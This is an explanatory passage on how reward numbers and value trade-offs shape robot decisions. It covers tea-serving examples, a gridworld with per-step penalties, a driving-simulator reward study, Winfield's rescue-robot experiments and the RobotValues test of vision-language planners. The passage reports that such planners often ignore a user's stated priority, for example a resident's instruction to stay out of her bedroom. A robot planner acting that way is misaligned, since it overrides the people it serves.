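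The robot's choice also changes if she measures regret in minutes of health instead of cups. She can describe the same range by fixing the scald at 2,016 minutes and letting the value of a cup vary from about 10.1 minutes down to 0.14. The largest regret is now 2.03 minutes for lukewarm tea and 1.94 for hot tea, so the robot serves hot tea. The possible exchange rates are the same as before, but changing the unit multiplies the regrets by a different number at each end of the range, and the rule compares the regrets at the two ends.

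Giving each rate a probability doesn't avoid this. If she thinks there is a 95% chance that a scald is worth 200 cups and a 5% chance that it is worth 14,200, the average is 900 cups and the tea should be lukewarm. If she averages in minutes instead, a cup is worth about 9.6 minutes, so a scald is worth about 210 cups and the tea should be hot. She can resolve the conflict by asking which value she is unsure of and holding the other fixed. For example, if she knows how much the drinker enjoys tea but not how bad a burn would be for the drinker, she should fix the value of the tea.

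It may be simpler to ask the drinker. Without an answer, the robot would serve lukewarm tea, given those probabilities and outcomes measured in cups. Learning the true rate would be worth about 0.19 of a cup per serving, because 95 times in 100 the robot would find out that it could serve the tea hot. At three cups a day, that comes to about 209 cups over a year, which makes a few minutes of questions worthwhile.

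### Adding a constant to every step

A constant added to every step's reward adds more to the total in longer sequences, so it can change the robot's choice. Suppose each sequence ends when the robot serves tea or refuses to. The constant is added 20 times if the robot serves the tea hot, 60 times if it lets the tea cool and serves it lukewarm, and once if it refuses.

Adding 0.01 to each step makes the totals about 1.00 for hot tea, 1.20 for lukewarm tea and 0.01 for refusing. The robot now serves lukewarm tea because it takes longer. Subtracting 0.05 from each step instead makes the totals about −0.20, −2.40 and −0.05, and the robot refuses because refusing is quick. A designer can prevent this by making every sequence last equally long, with waiting counted as a step, so that each gets the same total bonus or penalty.

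The usual textbook example is a small grid from *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's book on artificial intelligence. Gao (2021) works through a version for her students in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*. A robot starts in one corner and leaves by one of two exits, worth +1 and −1.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Start | | | |
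| Row 2 | | Wall | | −1 exit |
| Row 3 | | | | +1 exit |

The robot can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. If it hits a wall or the edge, it stays where it is. Entering any other square gives the same small reward or penalty, and Gao shows how the best policy changes with that number.

| Reward for each step | Best policy |
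|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Generally head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit |
| Between −0.4278 and −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1 exit, even past the −1 exit |
| −0.04 | Go the long way round from most of the top row, but accept some risk when next to the −1 exit |
| Between −0.0221 and 0 | Take no risk of reaching the −1 exit |
| Above 0 | Never leave |

Other policies are best in the gaps between these ranges. The square to the left of the −1 exit shows how the robot trades time for safety. At −0.04 per step, the robot there tries to go down toward the +1 exit. Each attempt has a 10% chance of a slip into the −1 exit, so a robot that keeps trying until it leaves the square has about a one in nine chance of ending up there. When the penalty per step is close to zero, the robot drives into the wall on its left instead. The wall blocks it, but after five attempts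 on average it slips up or down, and it can never slip backward into the −1 exit.

In all of these cases, the value of the bad exit stayed the same, and the penalty for taking time determined how much danger the robot accepted. A designer who raises the penalty for delay to make a tea robot faster may therefore make it more reckless without changing the code that deals with scalds.

The grid also shows that adding a small constant to every reward can change the robot's behavior for the worse. If the designer adds 0.05 to every reward in the −0.04 version, each step earns +0.01 and the robot never leaves. If she subtracts 0.06 instead, each step costs 0.10 and the robot takes the short route past the −1 exit. The constant also changes the value of every exit, but this doesn't affect the choice between routes that end, because each includes exactly one exit.

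### Adding a risk term to a driving reward

In the grid, a program can compute the best policy exactly. A car that learns from camera images by trial and error may not find the best policy for its reward, so a designer has to train it and see what it does. *Balancing Progress and Safety* reports such an experiment, in which a car in a driving simulator trained with three versions of a reward function to cross intersections that had no traffic lights.

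The basic version rewarded progress and penalized breaking traffic rules. The second version added penalties for straying from the center of the lane, driving at the wrong speed and jerky movement. The third also penalized risk before any collision, calculated from the distance to other vehicles and the space or time left to avoid them. The risk term had the same weight as progress, while lane position and speed had a quarter of that weight and smoothness a sixteenth. The cars had the same design and amount of training, and were tested at three intersections not used in training. In each pair of figures below, the first is for half of the maximum traffic and the second is for the maximum.

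| Reward function | Collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and progress | 42.5% / 61.9% | 23.2% / 16.7% | 34.2% / 21.2% |
| With driving style and comfort | 35.5% / 62.7% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 64.0% / 36.3% |
| With risk as well | 19.6% / 38.8% | 7.3% / 12.8% | 73.1% / 48.4% |

With the style and comfort terms, the car almost never left the road, but these terms did not reduce collisions in heavy traffic. The risk term reduced collisions in heavy traffic by 24 percentage points, but the car then left the road in 12.8% of trips. *Balancing Progress and Safety* presents this as a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and finishing the task.

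The risk term is a more likely cause of that trade-off than the penalties at the end of a trip. It penalized every moment spent close to another vehicle, which probably pushed the car toward the edge of the road. The end-of-trip penalties were 1 unit for leaving the road and 0.5 to 1 for a collision, depending on its speed, so they gave no incentive to leave the road to avoid a slow collision. A new penalty can change how often other kinds of harm happen, and a designer who tracked only collisions would have missed that change.

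The remaining collisions may also be partly due to the numbers. Reaching the goal was worth at most 1 unit, and running out of time carried no penalty. If only these final rewards are counted and staying put scores 0, setting off was worthwhile up to a 50% chance of a full-speed collision. Rewards and penalties along the way complicate this calculation, but Knox and colleagues found the same kind of leniency in their audit. A designer who wanted a collision rate far below 38.8% would have to raise the collision penalty and add a risk term, then test whether the car could still learn to drive.

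### Two "humans" and one rescuer

The roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues tested a robot that scores danger to others and acts on the scores. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) uses the example of a robot and a person near a hole in the ground. The robot simulates each of its possible moves and scores the danger of the predicted result for itself and for the person. The score is 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

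| Robot's move | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right, into the person's path | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If every move leaves the person equally safe, the robot picks a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the move least dangerous to the person. In this case, it moves into the person's path and accepts a collision to prevent the fall.

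Winfield and colleagues' rule uses only the order of the person's scores, so it is much less sensitive to the numbers than adding the person's and robot's scores would be. Adding them also favors the collision, which totals 8 against 10 for standing still. But if a collision scored 6 for each of them, its total would be 12, and a robot that added the scores would stand still and let the person fall. Under Winfield and colleagues' rule, the robot would intervene at any collision score below 10. As with any strict ordering of goals, the drawback is that the robot would also wreck itself to lower the person's danger from 4 to 3.9. The scores also ignore how likely each outcome is, apart from what the simulation predicts.

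Winfield and colleagues ran the experiments with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One was the rescuer, and another played the human and could not detect the hole, a virtual square 60 centimeters wide. The rescuer chose among about 30 destinations, and every half second the software simulated the next ten seconds for each one. Because there were so many options, a formula replaced the fixed scores. It favored destinations near the rescuer's goal and, when the simulation predicted a fall, destinations near the robot in danger.

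When alone, the rescuer always avoided the hole. When another robot stood in for a human, the rescuer intercepted it in every run. Winfield and colleagues then sent two "humans" toward the hole from equal distances and ran the test 33 times. The rescuer saved at least one of them in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. In the other runs, about 14, it saved neither, although it had reliably saved a "human" when there was only one.

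The two rescues were equally valuable, so a small difference could change which one the rescuer chose. Any successful rescue was largely luck. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same time, and sometimes the software detected danger to one of them first. In a run where neither had the advantage, the rescuer tried to save both and reached neither in time.

*Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes a repeat of the experiment with humanoid NAO robots. In three of five trials, the rescuing robot set off toward one "human" and then turned toward the other. Winfield calls the robot "pathologically indecisive" and attributes this partly to its software, which reevaluates everything about once a second. He and his colleagues had deliberately given it no rule for choosing whom to save first.

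A near tie is harmless when the robot chooses only once, because either action will do about equally well, but it becomes dangerous when the robot can reconsider every second and each change of plan wastes time. More accurate danger scores wouldn't have helped, since the two "humans" really were in equal danger. The designer could instead make the robot keep its current target unless another becomes better by a clear margin, or include the time lost by turning around in the simulation. A tea robot with a scald loss of 403 could have the same problem if its estimate of the risk kept changing, repeatedly starting to carry the cup over and then stopping to let it cool.

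### Planners with no written utilities

All of these tests assume that the designer can find a number and change it. Many newer robots plan with a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. The model has learned which action to suggest from large amounts of data, and its code contains no set value, such as −200 for a scald. Its choices may still imply rates of exchange between safety, privacy and convenience, but the designer has to infer them from its behavior.

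In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) built a test for this called RobotValues. It has 8,707 household scenes, each with an artificial image from the robot's point of view, a description of the robot's task, and a list of possible actions that favor different values. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall and crying. A robot that put safety first would mop the floor, while one that put her feelings first would try to comfort her. Language models generated the scenes, the actions and the reactions of the people affected, and another model labeled each action with the value it served. Han and colleagues checked samples of the automatic filtering, and one of them looked through all the remaining images.

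Ten models used by roboticists were first asked to pick the most appropriate action. Their choices were summarized with Bradley-Terry scores, which estimate the strength of each option from how often it beats others, much like chess ratings. Safety and fitting in with people's routines scored high with most models, and privacy scored low.

These scores resemble utilities but can't replace them. They measure how often actions labeled "safety" beat actions labeled "privacy" in this set of scenes, regardless of how serious the danger or intrusion is. A puddle by the stairs and a gas leak both count as safety. A designer couldn't use the scores to decide how large a risk of a fall would justify walking in on someone in the bath.

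Han and colleagues then told each model which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action in 65% to 80% of cases when that value matched their usual choice, but in only 13% to 25% when it conflicted. Random picks would have succeeded about 20% of the time, and six of the ten models did worse than that. Misunderstanding explains only part of the failure, because models followed the conflicting instruction in only 16% to 29% of cases even when they could correctly say which value an action served.

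In a written decision model, a designer can give privacy more weight by raising a number, and once that number passes the switch point, the robot always acts differently. Telling these planners to give privacy more weight had almost no reliable effect. For example, a resident who told such a robot to stay out of her bedroom, even if it might be useful there, could not count on it to obey.

Han and colleagues further trained one small model on 70% of the scenes. On scenes it had not seen, its success with conflicting instructions rose from 18% to 78%. Some of that gain may come from learning how actions are labeled in these scenes, because its score on a separate test of values in written answers rose only from 48% to 53.5%. The models whose names give their size have at most eight billion parameters, and much larger ones may follow such instructions better without extra training.

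More obedience isn't always an improvement. A model that follows whichever value the user names will put speed before safety if she asks, even with a toddler in the kitchen. A manufacturer may want the robot to resist that instruction but follow the one about the bedroom. With written utilities, the manufacturer could let the resident choose her own trade-offs and set a minimum penalty for harm to other people. A model without written utilities would have to learn the distinction from examples, and the manufacturer could only test whether it had.

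One such test would adapt the two-way table by showing the planner the same kitchen many times and changing only the stated risk of a scald, from 1 in a million up to 1 in ten. The tester would then repeat the series with a blister or a deep burn as the likely injury. If the planner switches from hot to lukewarm tea at some risk, and at a lower risk when the burn is worse, the tester can calculate the exchange rate implied by these rough switch points. If the switch point moves whenever the tester rewords the request or reorders the list of actions, the planner has no stable exchange rate.
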